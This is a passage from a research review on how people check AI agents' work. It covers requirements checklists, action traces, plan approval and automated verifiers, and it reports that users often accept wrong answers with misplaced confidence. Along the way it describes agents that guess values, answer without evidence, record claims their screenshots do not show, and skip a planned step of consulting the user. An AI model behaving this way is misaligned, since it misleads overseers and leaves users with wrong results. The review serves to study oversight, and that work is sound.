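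Some participants used the live pages as a starting point for their own checks. Others, despite seeing detailed information about the agent's execution, mainly confirmed that it had taken the actions they expected and accepted the answer without carefully checking whether those actions were correct. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants submitted the right one in 67.9% of cases with HANSEL and 60.7% without it, a difference of two answers out of 28. Their average confidence across all tasks rose much more clearly, from 4.82 without HANSEL to 6.05 with it on a seven-point scale. HANSEL also saved them time.

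People's explanations of their own judgments are limited evidence. Participants may have decided that an answer looked right for some other reason and mentioned the process when the researchers asked them to justify it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also do not report the reasons separately for each design, so their count cannot show whether the Flowchart led to this kind of reasoning more often than the other summaries did.

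### Assumptions and missing information

Half of the participants praised the lists of assumptions, and two used them to find errors. One participant said that citations lead users along the path the agent took, while assumptions remind them that other options exist. In the aquarium example, the screenshots might show that the agent copied every price correctly from the page for non-residents, but a family living in Seattle would still need the listed assumption about residency to realise that the agent had used the wrong page.

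Assumptions are also a common source of mistakes in data analysis by agents. *MUSE* (2026), which tested a system that warns people about such mistakes, found that 56% of them were unverified assumptions about how a dataset was organised. People tended to act on warnings that came with a specific fix and to leave unresolved those that required knowledge of the subject. An assumption in the Specification resembles the second kind of warning, because the user has to work out whether it is wrong and how much it matters. One participant in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggested putting the most important assumptions first.

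Participants also valued seeing what the agent had failed to find. One ranked the Specification highest for this reason and said the other two summaries conveyed confidence in the result "when there really wasn't any." Six participants wanted more help understanding when and why the agent had not found something. The Specification could not fully explain this, because an empty box could mean either that information was missing or that it contradicted the requirement.

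An empty box in the checklist can mean that an option fails a requirement or that the agent found no evidence either way, and this affects what the user should do next. In one task, the agent had to find gyms within 200 metres of Tompkins Square Park that offer fitness classes before 7 a.m., and it wrongly answered that there were none. If the box beside "has a class before 7 a.m." is empty because a gym's timetable starts at 8 a.m., the user can rule that gym out. If the box is empty because the agent never found the timetable, the gym may still qualify, and the user needs to look for the timetable or call the gym. The researchers gave these two cases different symbols in their next interface.

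Showing the process can also reveal missing information. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that had to find the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to the Mummers Museum in Philadelphia. It answered from what it called "domain knowledge" without relying on any web page. HANSEL would show no evidence pages for this answer, which might prompt the user to check it. Eight participants in the comparison of summaries paid attention to the agent's sources. Some were concerned that it had taken information from AI-generated summaries on search pages, or from the titles of search results, without opening the websites. A Flowchart could include these details as easily as a checklist could.

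Rosset and colleagues found that models that wrote such checklists themselves often added requirements the user had never stated, and that a model that wrote and scored the requirements in one step tailored them to what the agent had done. For the aquarium, it might write "youth price estimated from available information," a requirement that a guess would satisfy. They solved this by having the model write the requirements from the request alone, before seeing the agent's work. This does not work for assumptions that arise during the task, so whoever lists those has to rely on a record of what the agent did.

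### Losing track of the process

A reasonable process misled many participants, but they also had difficulty without one. They returned to the full trace to understand the process eight times with the Specification, four times with the Flowchart and twice with the Citation summary. One participant found the Specification so confusing that they mostly checked the whole trace. Another said it felt "too discrete" and did not know how to use it to reach a decision.

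The agent's steps depend on each other, and a checklist hides this. If the agent opens the wrong aquarium's website, every price it reads afterwards is useless, even if it copies each one correctly. Someone following the steps in order can stop at that first mistake. In a list of requirements, the same mistake might appear beside one item while the others look fine. A participant described this problem with the Citation summary, which could present steps out of order. They said that when they saw an early error, they knew nothing after it was reliable, but that this was hard to tell if the order was reversed.

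People also differ in how much they want to follow the order of events. HANSEL can show its pages together in a grid or one at a time in the order the agent visited them. Eight of the 14 participants used only the grid, while three relied mainly on the ordered view. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to describe their ideal system, several combined two of the designs or wanted the display to change with the task.

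The effort of reconstructing the process may even have helped. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that a display without much context might encourage people to think harder. Participants spent about nine minutes on wrong results with the Specification and seven with the Flowchart, and some of the extra errors they found with the Specification may have come from the added time or from the trace itself. But time alone cannot explain all the differences. Participants spent only about five minutes on wrong results with the Citation summary and still judged them more accurately than with the Flowchart, although the Citation summary's more lenient scoring may have contributed.

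### Form and content changed together

The ranking of the three designs in this study is consistent with the idea that people catch more errors when an explanation is organised around the outcome rather than the process. However, the designs also differed in other ways that could have produced the same ranking.

Each design had its own questions, so the researchers could not compare how well people judged the same answer with different summaries. Some of the wrong answers were probably much easier to doubt than others. With the Specification, the agent claimed that no gym near Tompkins Square Park had an early class, which might surprise anyone who knows New York. With the Flowchart, one wrong answer was a link to dog genome files, and few people could tell it was the wrong link without investigating. If the researchers had swapped these questions, the gap between the designs might have narrowed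 or disappeared.

The perfect score on the Specification's correct result has a similar problem. The question asked how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Children's Museum, and eight of the twelve participants had already worked on the same question about an aquarium in the first study. They knew what steps it required and what could go wrong, an advantage they did not have with the other designs' questions.

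Even if the questions had been identical, the study could not have separated the effect of a summary's form from the effect of its content. Only the Specification listed assumptions and marked requirements that the agent had not met. It may have worked better simply because it told people about problems that the other summaries left out. If so, adding "youth price not found" to a Flowchart might help as much as replacing the Flowchart with a checklist. Alternatively, the checklist may help because it directs people to each condition of the request, even when every box is ticked.

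An experiment by Rosset and colleagues gives some support to the idea that content matters. At least two trained annotators reviewed each of 106 agent runs. They first saw the request, a list of unscored criteria and a record of the agent's actions, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. After seeing the software's verdict and its score for each criterion, they changed 16.6% of their judgments, nearly always from success to failure. The criteria were the same both times, so having a checklist had not been enough to reveal these failures.

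The experiment had no group that took a second look without the scores, so some annotators might have found the same errors just by looking again. Others may have deferred to the software, which had rejected 62% of the runs that people judged successful before they saw its verdict. Some of the changes from success to failure may therefore have been mistakes. Annotators also saw the verdict and the scores together, so the result does not show how much the marked checklist contributed on its own.

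A better test of the three summaries would use the same questions for every design, with different people seeing each combination. It would also vary the content separately from the design, for example by testing both the flowchart and the checklist with and without assumptions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest adding assumptions to a flowchart. Such a test would need more people. If the true rates of catching wrong results were 39% and 65%, researchers would need roughly 54 independent judgments per design for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. The final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues instead compared the agent's full trace alone with the trace plus a requirements checklist.

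## A requirements checklist linked to the action trace

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues kept the agent's full trace in both conditions and added a checklist to one. Participants accepted exactly as many wrong answers with the checklist as without it, and they seem to have been more confident in the wrong answers they accepted when they had the checklist.

Twelve new people took part, all employees of a large technology firm with some experience of agents. Each judged eight of Magentic-UI's answers to questions from AssistantBench. The agent ran on GPT-5, a state-of-the-art model at the time. Participants saw four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface, and two answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and which questions appeared with each, so an easy set of questions could not favour one display, as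 it could in the comparison of three summaries. For each answer, participants judged whether it was correct, answering "yes" or "no", rated their confidence in that verdict from 1 to 7 and explained why.

### The linked interface

The ordinary display contained the agent's text, its screenshots, its final summary and icons that linked steps to screenshots. The new interface kept all of this and added a checklist developed from the Specification in the second study.

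Each requirement has one of three symbols. A green check mark means the agent met the requirement, a yellow question mark means this is unknown, and a red X means the evidence contradicts it. The agent's assumptions follow in a second list. Every item has a brief explanation and small icons for the relevant screenshots, text or code. Clicking an icon scrolls the trace to the right place and highlights it. The links also work in reverse, so a user who selects a highlighted price in a screenshot can see which requirement it supports. Another icon opens the original website.

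In the invented aquarium answer, "all prices come from the aquarium" would have a yellow question mark. Clicking its icons might show the step where the agent failed to find a youth price, along with the ticket page it was viewing. The user could then look for the price on the aquarium's website. A red X would appear if, for example, the agent had calculated the cost of three visits when the family planned four.

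The links were added because some people had found the Specification disconnected from the agent's process. All twelve participants used the text of the trace at some point, compared with half in the second study. One said they had to read a lot of the ordinary trace to find the agent's assumptions, whereas the new interface clearly showed that the agent had chosen the most common of several dog breeds. But five participants still found the amount to check overwhelming, and six said the interface took a lot of learning. People who used it every day might do better than these participants, who had only an hour.

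The new interface also had highlights, links to websites and a short summary with citations, which most participants ignored. The study therefore tests all these features together with the checklist and cannot isolate the checklist's effect.

### The same number of missed errors

The paper reports these averages, effect sizes and 95% confidence intervals. Confidence is on the seven-point scale.

| Measure | Trace only | New interface | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
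|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 72.92% | 77.08% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when rejecting a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 (−0.41 to 1.23) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
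| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

Accuracy rose by about four percentage points, but this figure combines right and wrong answers. The paper does not give separate counts, though they can be calculated. Twelve people each judged two wrong and two right answers with each display, giving 24 verdicts of each kind per display. The accuracy figures correspond to 35 correct verdicts out of 48 with the trace alone and 37 with the new interface. The following split fits those totals and reproduces the overall averages for time and confidence.

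| Verdict (calculated) | Trace only | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

People therefore accepted 46% of wrong answers with either display, so the interface did not help them catch more of the errors it was designed to expose. Acceptance of right answers rose from 92% to 100%, which increased discrimination from 46 to 54 points. The whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer rejections of right answers, and the people who made those rejections had an average confidence of only 1.5 in them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a paper on agents' summaries of their work, says that the interface improved confidence more than accuracy.

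The sample is too small to rule out a real effect. Even if all 48 judgments of wrong answers were independent, a 95% interval for the difference in wrong-answer acceptance would run from about 28 percentage points lower with the new interface to 28 points higher, so the interface might prevent many errors or cause many.

Participants who rejected a wrong answer did so 41 seconds faster on average with the new interface. This is the best evidence in its favour, although the interval for this difference includes zero. Accepting a right answer took about three and a half minutes with either interface. If most of an agent's answers are right, the new interface would therefore save little time overall.

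The displays may have looked more alike in the study than they would in everyday use, because participants could browse the web freely and many did the task themselves. Someone who looks up the aquarium's prices and calculates the saving has little need for either display. Several participants said they would not normally put in that much effort, especially when little was at stake. A person who relied only on the display might benefit more from the checklist, or might be misled by it more often.

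Participants in the third study also had a target of five minutes per answer, after which a timer turned red. People in the second study spent much longer on wrong results with the Specification and judged more of them accurately. The target might explain the lower success rate in the third study, but so might the differences in the questions, the model behind the agent and the way of timing. Participants also could not answer "insufficient information," so anyone who could not resolve a yellow question mark had to say "yes" or "no" and could express doubt only through the confidence rating.

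### Confidence in missed errors

With the trace alone, people were more confident on average when they accepted a right answer (5.05) than when they accepted a wrong one (3.64). With the checklist, their average confidence was about the same for right answers (4.71) and wrong ones (4.82). Someone who rechecked the answers they had accepted with some doubt would therefore have caught more errors with the trace alone than with the checklist.

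The evidence for this change is weak. The interval for the increase in confidence in accepted wrong answers starts at 0.01, so it barely excludes zero. It is the only one of the nine intervals in the paper's results that does. If the interface had no effect on anything and the nine comparisons were independent, at least one interval would exclude zero about 37% of the time. The comparison uses 11 judgments per display and treats them as if they came from 22 different people, but there were only 12 participants. The errors missed with each display may also have come from different people or different questions.

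The increase is more plausible because HANSEL, the system by Zhang and colleagues, also raised people's confidence without a clear improvement on wrong answers. But the confidence result covers all answers, so it does not show how confident people were about the errors they missed.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not test whether the added confidence led to worse decisions. It could, for example, lead someone to buy the annual passes without first calling the aquarium. To test this, researchers would have to let participants choose between acting on an answer, paying for another check and leaving the task unfinished.

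### Check marks and easy checks

In this study, a green check mark only repeated what the agent had recorded in its trace, whether or not it was true. If the aquarium agent had recorded its guess as a real price, the user would have seen the same false claim in both the trace and the checklist, where the check mark would have made it look confirmed.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these highly visible marks may have contributed to the higher confidence. One participant said that the check mark made the system seem "100% confident," with no indication of how sure it really was. The researchers did not test this explanation. A direct test would show some people the same checklist without the marks and compare their verdicts and confidence with those of people who saw the marks.

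Programmers showed a similar pattern when checks failed to reveal an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's solutions were correct, some had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and others had a defect that the checks did not catch. Participants readily identified faulty code when a failure was visible. They often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident, because they ran only generic checks, found no evidence of the defect or misread the evidence they had. The visible and silent defects were different errors, so the study does not isolate the effect of a passed check, but it suggests that people use check results to decide when to look more closely. One of the twelve people the researchers interviewed beforehand said they did not go through much of an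 agent's work "unless it is not working."

Participants in the checklist study also tended to check whatever was easiest. Nine of the twelve checked calculations, and four checked whether the screenshots matched the text, while missing an error elsewhere. In the aquarium example, a careful user could confirm that four visits at $110 cost $440, that $440 minus $300 is $140, and that the adult price matches the page. All three checks succeed, but none concerns the youth price. Each success may still make the user more confident in the whole answer.

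A long checklist may encourage this because it offers many items that a person can confirm quickly. One participant predicted that they would check only some of the requirements if there were too many, but would still be glad to have the list. Such a list could increase a person's confidence even in the items they haven't checked.

Some people judged whether the checklist was sensible but not whether its claims were true. Only two participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's plan seemed reasonable, fewer than in the second study. One of them said that the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, and concluded that the results were correct. The user can use a sensible requirement to decide what to check, but it isn't evidence that the agent met it.

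Other errors involve information that the agent never looked for. Every participant said the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one answer, and three wondered whether it had missed better sources. One said they could check certain facts but not whether the search had been complete. For "find the cheapest apartment," a screenshot of one apartment's price can be accurate while a cheaper apartment is listed on the next page. The assumptions list helps only if someone has thought to write "no cheaper apartments appear on other pages." Two participants became suspicious when the list was very short or empty, which they took as a sign that details were missing.

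### Generating the checklist automatically

A working version of the interface would need software to write the requirements, decide which ones the agent met, list its assumptions and link each item to evidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose predicting the requirements when the agent makes its plan and having separate automated judges track them as it works. They warn that such a system may make mistakes that their handmade version did not, so researchers would have to test it with users again. Several 2026 systems automate parts of this design, and their results suggest which mistakes are likely.

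#### Writing and marking the requirements

The software by Rosset and colleagues writes a list of criteria for a task and scores each one against the agent's actions and screenshots. When the agent's claims conflict with the screenshots, the screenshots take precedence. An earlier version tended to add requirements the user hadn't asked for. For example, when a user asked only for a live music event and songs by its artists on Spotify, it added ticket information and links. In a checklist shown to users, these extra requirements would distract them and could put red marks beside a good answer.

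A checklist designed to score an agent fairly can also mislead someone who wants to use the agent's answer. Rosset and colleagues' software scores each criterion on the information the agent had at that point, to avoid penalising the agent twice for one mistake. In one task, the agent had to find the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest last name. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer, and looked up his net worth. It lost points for choosing the wrong person but none for reporting that person's net worth. If a display showed these scores as symbols, the user would see a green mark beside a number that does not answer the question. The display would therefore need to show the software's separate verdict on the outcome prominently.

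The software's overall verdicts tended to be too strict. On two sets of runs by web agents, it passed 1% and 8% of the runs people had judged unsuccessful, but failed 32% and 31% of those judged successful. A user who often saw good answers marked as failures might reject them or learn to ignore the marks. The process also requires many calls to a language model, such as 65 for a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria.

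A checklist mark based on real evidence can still be wrong if the evidence concerns something else. An annotator who worked with Rosset and colleagues described an agent's search for a weekly house cleaner. The agent had selected a "weekly" filter on one website, so the annotator at first considered that requirement met. But the agent took its final recommendation from another source, and nothing showed that this cleaner offered weekly visits. A link from "weekly" to a screenshot of the filter would have looked convincing.

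The system in *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the three symbols in the linked interface, marking each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. To mark a requirement as met, it must observe the actual state, such as the contents of a file or a screenshot taken after the action. The agent's message that it saved a file can prompt the system to look for the file, but is not enough on its own. The system marks a requirement as unmet only after separate checks have refuted it. Under these rules, the log's claim that the pizza cart held three items would not get a check mark without a view of the cart, and a guessed youth price would remain unknown unless the agent had seen it on a page.

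Sun and colleagues compared the verdicts of their system, VeriCUA, with those of the benchmarks' own scoring programs. VeriCUA passed 7.7% of failed runs on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, and 13.9% on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. A language model that judged each run in a single pass passed about twice as many. But VeriCUA reached no verdict on 18% of the phone tasks and 22% of the desktop tasks. A user would have to investigate those cases and could start with the items marked unknown.

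Despite these rates, a run with a fully green checklist could still have failed. On OSWorld, about one in five of the runs that VeriCUA passed had failed. Many of these tasks change files or settings that software can inspect directly. Finding the cheapest apartment makes no such changes, so the system would have to rely on the pages the agent visited, and those may not list the cheapest apartment.

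#### Linking items to evidence

Automatic links introduce another kind of error. HANSEL uses GPT-5.4 to choose the pages that matter for an answer and the details to highlight on them. Zhang and colleagues compared its choices with human labels for 96 runs. The model found 86.3% of the pages that people considered necessary, and 80.2% of the pages it chose were ones people considered necessary. Two people judged 446 of its 532 highlighted details valid. Some of the others were not visible on the page, because the model had mistaken reasoning for page content.

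Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues avoided such errors by making the highlights themselves. An automatic checklist could leave out a page that contains the evidence against an answer. It could also include a highlight for text that does not exist, but the user would at least have a chance to notice this when looking for the text.

#### Tests with users

None of these studies has shown that an automatic checklist helps ordinary users reject wrong answers. Sun and colleagues measured agreement with benchmark labels. Rosset and colleagues showed their scored criteria only to trained annotators and had no comparison group. Zhang and colleagues tested HANSEL with ordinary users, but showed them evidence pages without a list of requirements. Users reached correct answers in an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it, so links to evidence can save time even when software chooses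 them.

Automating the checklist would also leave the agent's assumptions unaddressed. The lists by Rosset and colleagues and Sun and colleagues cover what the user asked for, so an assumption such as the $30 ticket or the family's residency would appear only if it affected one of those requirements. Participants in the checklist study thought seeing the assumptions would be more useful in everyday life than in the experiment, where the questions were not their own. Three disagreed with some of the agent's assumptions and would have changed them for their own tasks. Three asked to be able to edit the lists and have the agent act on the changes.

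A test with users should report separately on wrong answers that the software marks entirely green. Better marking would make these rarer, but people might also check them less carefully as they learned to trust the marks. If the software marked 10% of wrong answers entirely green and people accepted all of those, along with 30% of the wrong answers it flagged, they would accept 37% of wrong answers overall. Most of the wrong answers they accepted would be ones the software had flagged, so improving its accuracy further would help less than getting people to act on its warnings.

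## Plans shown before the agent acts

A user can correct a plan before the agent acts, whereas a requirements checklist appears after the agent has finished, when correcting an error may mean running the task again. If the plan for the aquarium question covered only three visits, the user could fix it before the agent opened any pages.

A plan is a process-based explanation without execution details, because the agent has not yet taken any steps. It can still reveal that the agent has misunderstood the request, if people notice. In the largest experiment on whether they do, participants trusted faulty plans exactly as often as sound ones.

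### Equal trust in faulty and sound plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people recruited online used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as setting alarms and paying a credit card bill. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old at the time, and acted in a simulation. It first wrote a plan with numbered steps and substeps, then turned each main step into a single action, such as booking a flight.

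The experiment had four groups. Half of the participants had to accept the agent's plan as written, and the other half could edit, add, delete or split steps. Within each half, some participants received whatever the agent produced, while others approved or changed its actions one at a time.

Participants said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome and, after the agent had acted, whether they trusted the execution. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5. Trust in a plan counted as calibrated if the participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower. Trust in the execution counted as calibrated if the participant trusted a correct result or distrusted a wrong one. The score is the share of judgments that were calibrated, so it works like overall accuracy and can hide the same problems.

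The agent's own plans were sound for three tasks and faulty for the other three. Someone who trusted every plan would therefore score 50%, which was also the participants' average. The table covers the 127 participants who could not edit the plans, and its last column covers the 63 of them who also could not influence the execution. The counts can be calculated from the rates in the paper.

| Task | Fault in the plan | Trusted the plan | Correct results |
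|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Both exchanges in one step | 107 of 127 | 0% |
| Credit card payment | No step to look up the full card number | 107 of 127 | 78% |
| Television repair | An unnecessary last step | 119 of 127 | 44% |
| Weekday alarms | None | 121 of 127 | 95% |
| Return flight | None | 109 of 127 | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | None | 103 of 127 | 6% |

Participants trusted the faulty plans as often as the sound ones, in 333 of 381 cases (87%) for each.

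Many participants also trusted the wrong results that followed. In the currency task, the agent bought the euros every time but never sold the dollars. After the agent had finished, 69 of the 127 participants (54%) still trusted the outcome. Fewer people trusted the outcome than had trusted the plan, so seeing the execution made some of them more careful.

He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people by looking plausible. The plans had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the user had asked for, and one participant could not find "any space for improvement." In the abstract, the researchers warn that users can easily "mistrust" agents whose plans seem plausible. "Mistrust" here means misplaced trust, since these participants trusted the agent too much.

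This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it. Every participant saw a plan, so we don't know how many would have trusted the same results without one. Regardless of how persuasively the plans were written, the faults were also hard to spot because participants had to predict how the software would interpret a sensible instruction. The currency plan mentioned both exchanges, and a person following it would have made both. It failed only because the software performs one action for each main step, a rule participants had learned in a tutorial. The last step of the repair plan was to send the user the reservation number, but the agent had no action for sending a message, so it requested the repair a second time. Participants might be better at spotting faults in a plan based on a misreading of the request.

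#### Sound plans with wrong results

The researchers' ratings of the plans also did not match the plans' outcomes. Participants had to say whether a plan would lead to a correct outcome. The credit card plan usually led to one, yet trusting it counted as a mistake. The plan for the trip to Japan nearly always led to the wrong itinerary, but trusting it counted as good judgment because the plan had the top rating.

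That plan told the agent to show the user several routes and ask them to choose one. When the agent worked alone, it chose the route itself, usually one that did not fit the request. Of the 63 people in the fully automatic group, 59 received a wrong itinerary, and based on the reported rates, at least 36 of them trusted it. As with the aquarium question, the plan was fine, but the agent got a detail wrong when carrying it out.

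Across all four groups, 717 plans had the top rating, but 235 of them (33%) led to wrong results, mostly on the trip to Japan. The agent succeeded only slightly less often with plans that had minor faults (59%, compared with 67% for top-rated plans). Even a person who could rate plans as well as the researchers would therefore have had to check the results.

#### Risk and plan quality together

The three tasks with faulty plans were also the three that people in a pilot study had considered riskier. The low scores on these tasks therefore don't show that people judge plans badly when money is at stake, since the faulty plans alone may explain them. To separate the two effects, the study would have needed some risky tasks with sound plans and some safe tasks with faulty ones.

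The paper also reports a strong correlation of 0.72 between a plan's quality and calibrated trust in it, but this could arise even if people don't judge good plans more skilfully. Trusting a plan counts as calibrated only if the plan is good, so people who trusted 87% of plans without reading them would produce a correlation of about 0.75.

### What editing and supervision changed

He and colleagues expected that people who edited plans or supervised actions would get better results and become better judges of the agent. Their findings supported none of their four hypotheses.

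| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Editing makes trust in plans more accurate | Not supported: the only significant difference was a decline on the alarm task |
| Editing improves task performance | Not supported: it helped with the currency task and did harm on the alarm task |
| Supervision makes trust in results more accurate | Not supported: no significant difference |
| Supervision improves task performance | Not supported overall: only the trip to Japan improved significantly |

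User involvement did improve performance when users could fix a specific fault. In the currency task, some people who could edit the plan split its overloaded step in two, which raised the share of correct results from zero to between 10% and 13%. In the Japan trip task, supervising the agent raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23% among people with unedited plans, because some of them noticed that the agent had chosen the wrong route.

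But editing also damaged sound plans. On the alarm task, people who had to accept the agent's plan got correct results 95% of the time without supervision and 89% with it, compared with 75% and 82% for people who could edit the plan. Across all six tasks, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The agent produced correct results in 54% of cases with no user involvement and 56% with both editing and supervision. Editing alone gave the lowest figure, 47%.

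The accuracy of people's trust barely differed across the four groups. Calibrated trust in plans averaged 51% in one group and 50% in the other three, and calibrated trust in results ranged from 64% to 66%. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could supervise the agent intervened at least once, so laziness does not explain the small differences. More likely, people correct the errors they notice and keep trusting work that contains errors they miss. Their corrections improve the result but not their judgment of the remaining work.

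Some of the researchers' choices favored user involvement. They excluded four participants as outliers for ending up with more than three low-quality plans, which was possible only for people who could edit plans. When they analyzed supervision, they also excluded every task in which editing had made the plan worse. This helps isolate the effect of supervision, but it also removes some of the harm users did. Even with these exclusions, the results did not support the hypotheses, though with about 60 people in each group, the study could have missed small benefits.

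Editing plans also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and supervision increased effort. People were less confident in their judgments of a plan if they could edit it, and in their judgments of the execution if they had supervised it. The requirements checklist, by contrast, seemed to raise confidence among people who accepted wrong answers. Lower confidence could be useful if it leads someone to check again, but participants here could express it only in a rating, and their decisions to trust or distrust were no more accurate.

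He et al. propose showing the agent's expected action beside each step while the user edits the plan. In the currency task, the user would see a single purchase of euros beside a step that describes two exchanges. One participant suggested working in rounds of making a plan, testing it, looking at the result and revising the plan. Both ideas would give people something more specific than a description of intentions, but the second requires a way to test the plan without changing anything.

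### Explained and revised plans

A plan is easier to judge when nothing can go wrong while it is carried out. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. A reader can check such a plan completely by following each move, because the plan does not depend on anything that could change, such as a web page or a price.

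Each participant judged two plans from each of four planners. One planner was a conventional search program whose plans were always right. The other three used GPT-4o, and half of their plans were wrong. The first GPT-4o planner showed only the plan, the second added an explanation, and the third let the participant choose a step from which the model would rewrite the rest of the plan.

Participants judged 76% of the model's plans correctly when they saw only the plan. Explanations raised this to 88%, a statistically significant improvement (*p* = 0.020). However, each explanation stated whether the plan was right. For example, a participant might read that the plan was wrong because the robot had failed to move a certain ball to a certain room, and only then decide whether to accept it. People who saw only the plan learned the answer after deciding. The study therefore compared people who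 had been told the answer with people who had not, and it is surprising that the first group still made mistakes.

The researchers wrote the explanations by hand. An agent that knew its plan was wrong could fix it, so users would rarely get such explanations from the agent itself. Separate software that checks plans might provide them, and the experiment suggests that most people would act on them.

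Revising plans seemed to affect trust more than judgment. Participants correctly judged 69% of the revised plans and 76% of the plans without revision, but the difference was not significant. Their trust in the planner rose from 4.12 to 4.45 on a seven-point scale after a revision, and fell slightly, from 3.97 to 3.85, without one. Half of the revised plans were still wrong, and Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed that a planner with a chance to revise would correct itself.

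The evidence for this is weak because the effect on trust was not statistically significant. The two groups also gave their second trust rating at different points. Participants who saw only the plan had just learned whether it was right, and half the time it was wrong. Those who had revised a plan had not learned whether theirs was right, and this alone could explain why they trusted the planner more.

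The paper does not report acceptance of right and wrong plans separately, so how often participants accepted the model's wrong plans can only be estimated roughly. Participants judged 88% of the search program's plans correctly, and because those plans were all right, they accepted 88% of them. If they accepted the model's right plans equally often, they must have accepted about 36% of its wrong ones when they saw only the plan. That is much lower than the 87% of faulty plans that people trusted in the experiment by He and colleagues. The tasks were very different, but the contrast fits the idea that people can judge a plan fairly well when they know exactly what each step will do.

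### Plans as stand-ins for behavior

Software developers have reason to put their effort into the plan, because correcting it takes less work than restarting an agent that has gone off track. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. The developers drafted plans with their agents, questioned the agents' design choices and divided large tasks into small ones. One sometimes wrote the central piece of code by hand when the agent kept misunderstanding the task. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. One had found that redirecting an agent did not get it back on track, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

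Based on the interviews, Dhanorkar and colleagues also claim that developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its behavior, and other researchers have since repeated this claim. They list it as the first of four shortcuts that developers used to review finished work. A developer looks at the plan instead of reading all the code, decides the plan is good and assumes the agent followed it. The phrase is the researchers' own, and they cite five of the 17 developers in support of it. One said, "I just look at the plan," and objected only if something in it seemed wrong. Another had begun to write detailed specifications that an agent could "blindly follow."

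These remarks show that some experienced users think this way, but not how many do or how many errors they miss as a result. The developer who just looked at the plan also said that only the end mattered, so it is unclear how far checking the plan had replaced checking the result. In contrast, another participant read and approved every line of code, and several relied on tests. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most participants gave their agents fairly small tasks, where an agent has less opportunity to depart from its plan.

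*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using agents weakens people's ability to oversee them. It cites the interviews as evidence that experienced developers treat a plan as a faithful proxy for what an agent will do, but it doesn't mention the size of the group, so the finding sounds more general. Passi worked on both papers, so the second is not independent support for the first.

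Whether the shortcut is safe depends on how closely agents follow their plans. The small models that Aghzal and colleagues tested often failed to complete a good plan, and the agent in the Japan task skipped a step where it should have consulted the user. Newer agents may follow plans more closely, but some developers still expect them to depart from the plan. One developer quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, described agents as "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time." Developers in that study kept the plan in view throughout the work because they did not rely on the agent to remember it.

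A written plan can improve an agent's work by settling choices that the agent might otherwise make badly. One of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that an agent may make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere. A plan can prevent some of these inconsistencies. But it provides no evidence of what the agent did unless someone compares it with the finished work, because its text would be the same if the agent had ignored it.

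A detailed plan can help with that comparison by giving the reviewer a list of requirements to check the outcome against. If the plan states that the pizza order should contain three items, the reviewer knows to count the items in the cart. A reviewer who takes the shortcut skips this check.

### Questions that make people examine a plan

Products that ask for approval before an agent acts rely on people reading what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue," in which people who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention. Approving plans could become just as automatic. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* looked for weak points in a plan by asking agents to criticise it or by comparing several agents' views. Another approach is to have users do some of the criticism themselves.

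A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think about an AI's output before they can continue. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to consider an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. In earlier experiments with single AI recommendations, these features reduced overreliance, but people found them frustrating. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested them on plans in an experiment with 214 people and five writing tasks, including analysing product reviews, tidying the minutes of a council meeting and summarising a news article.

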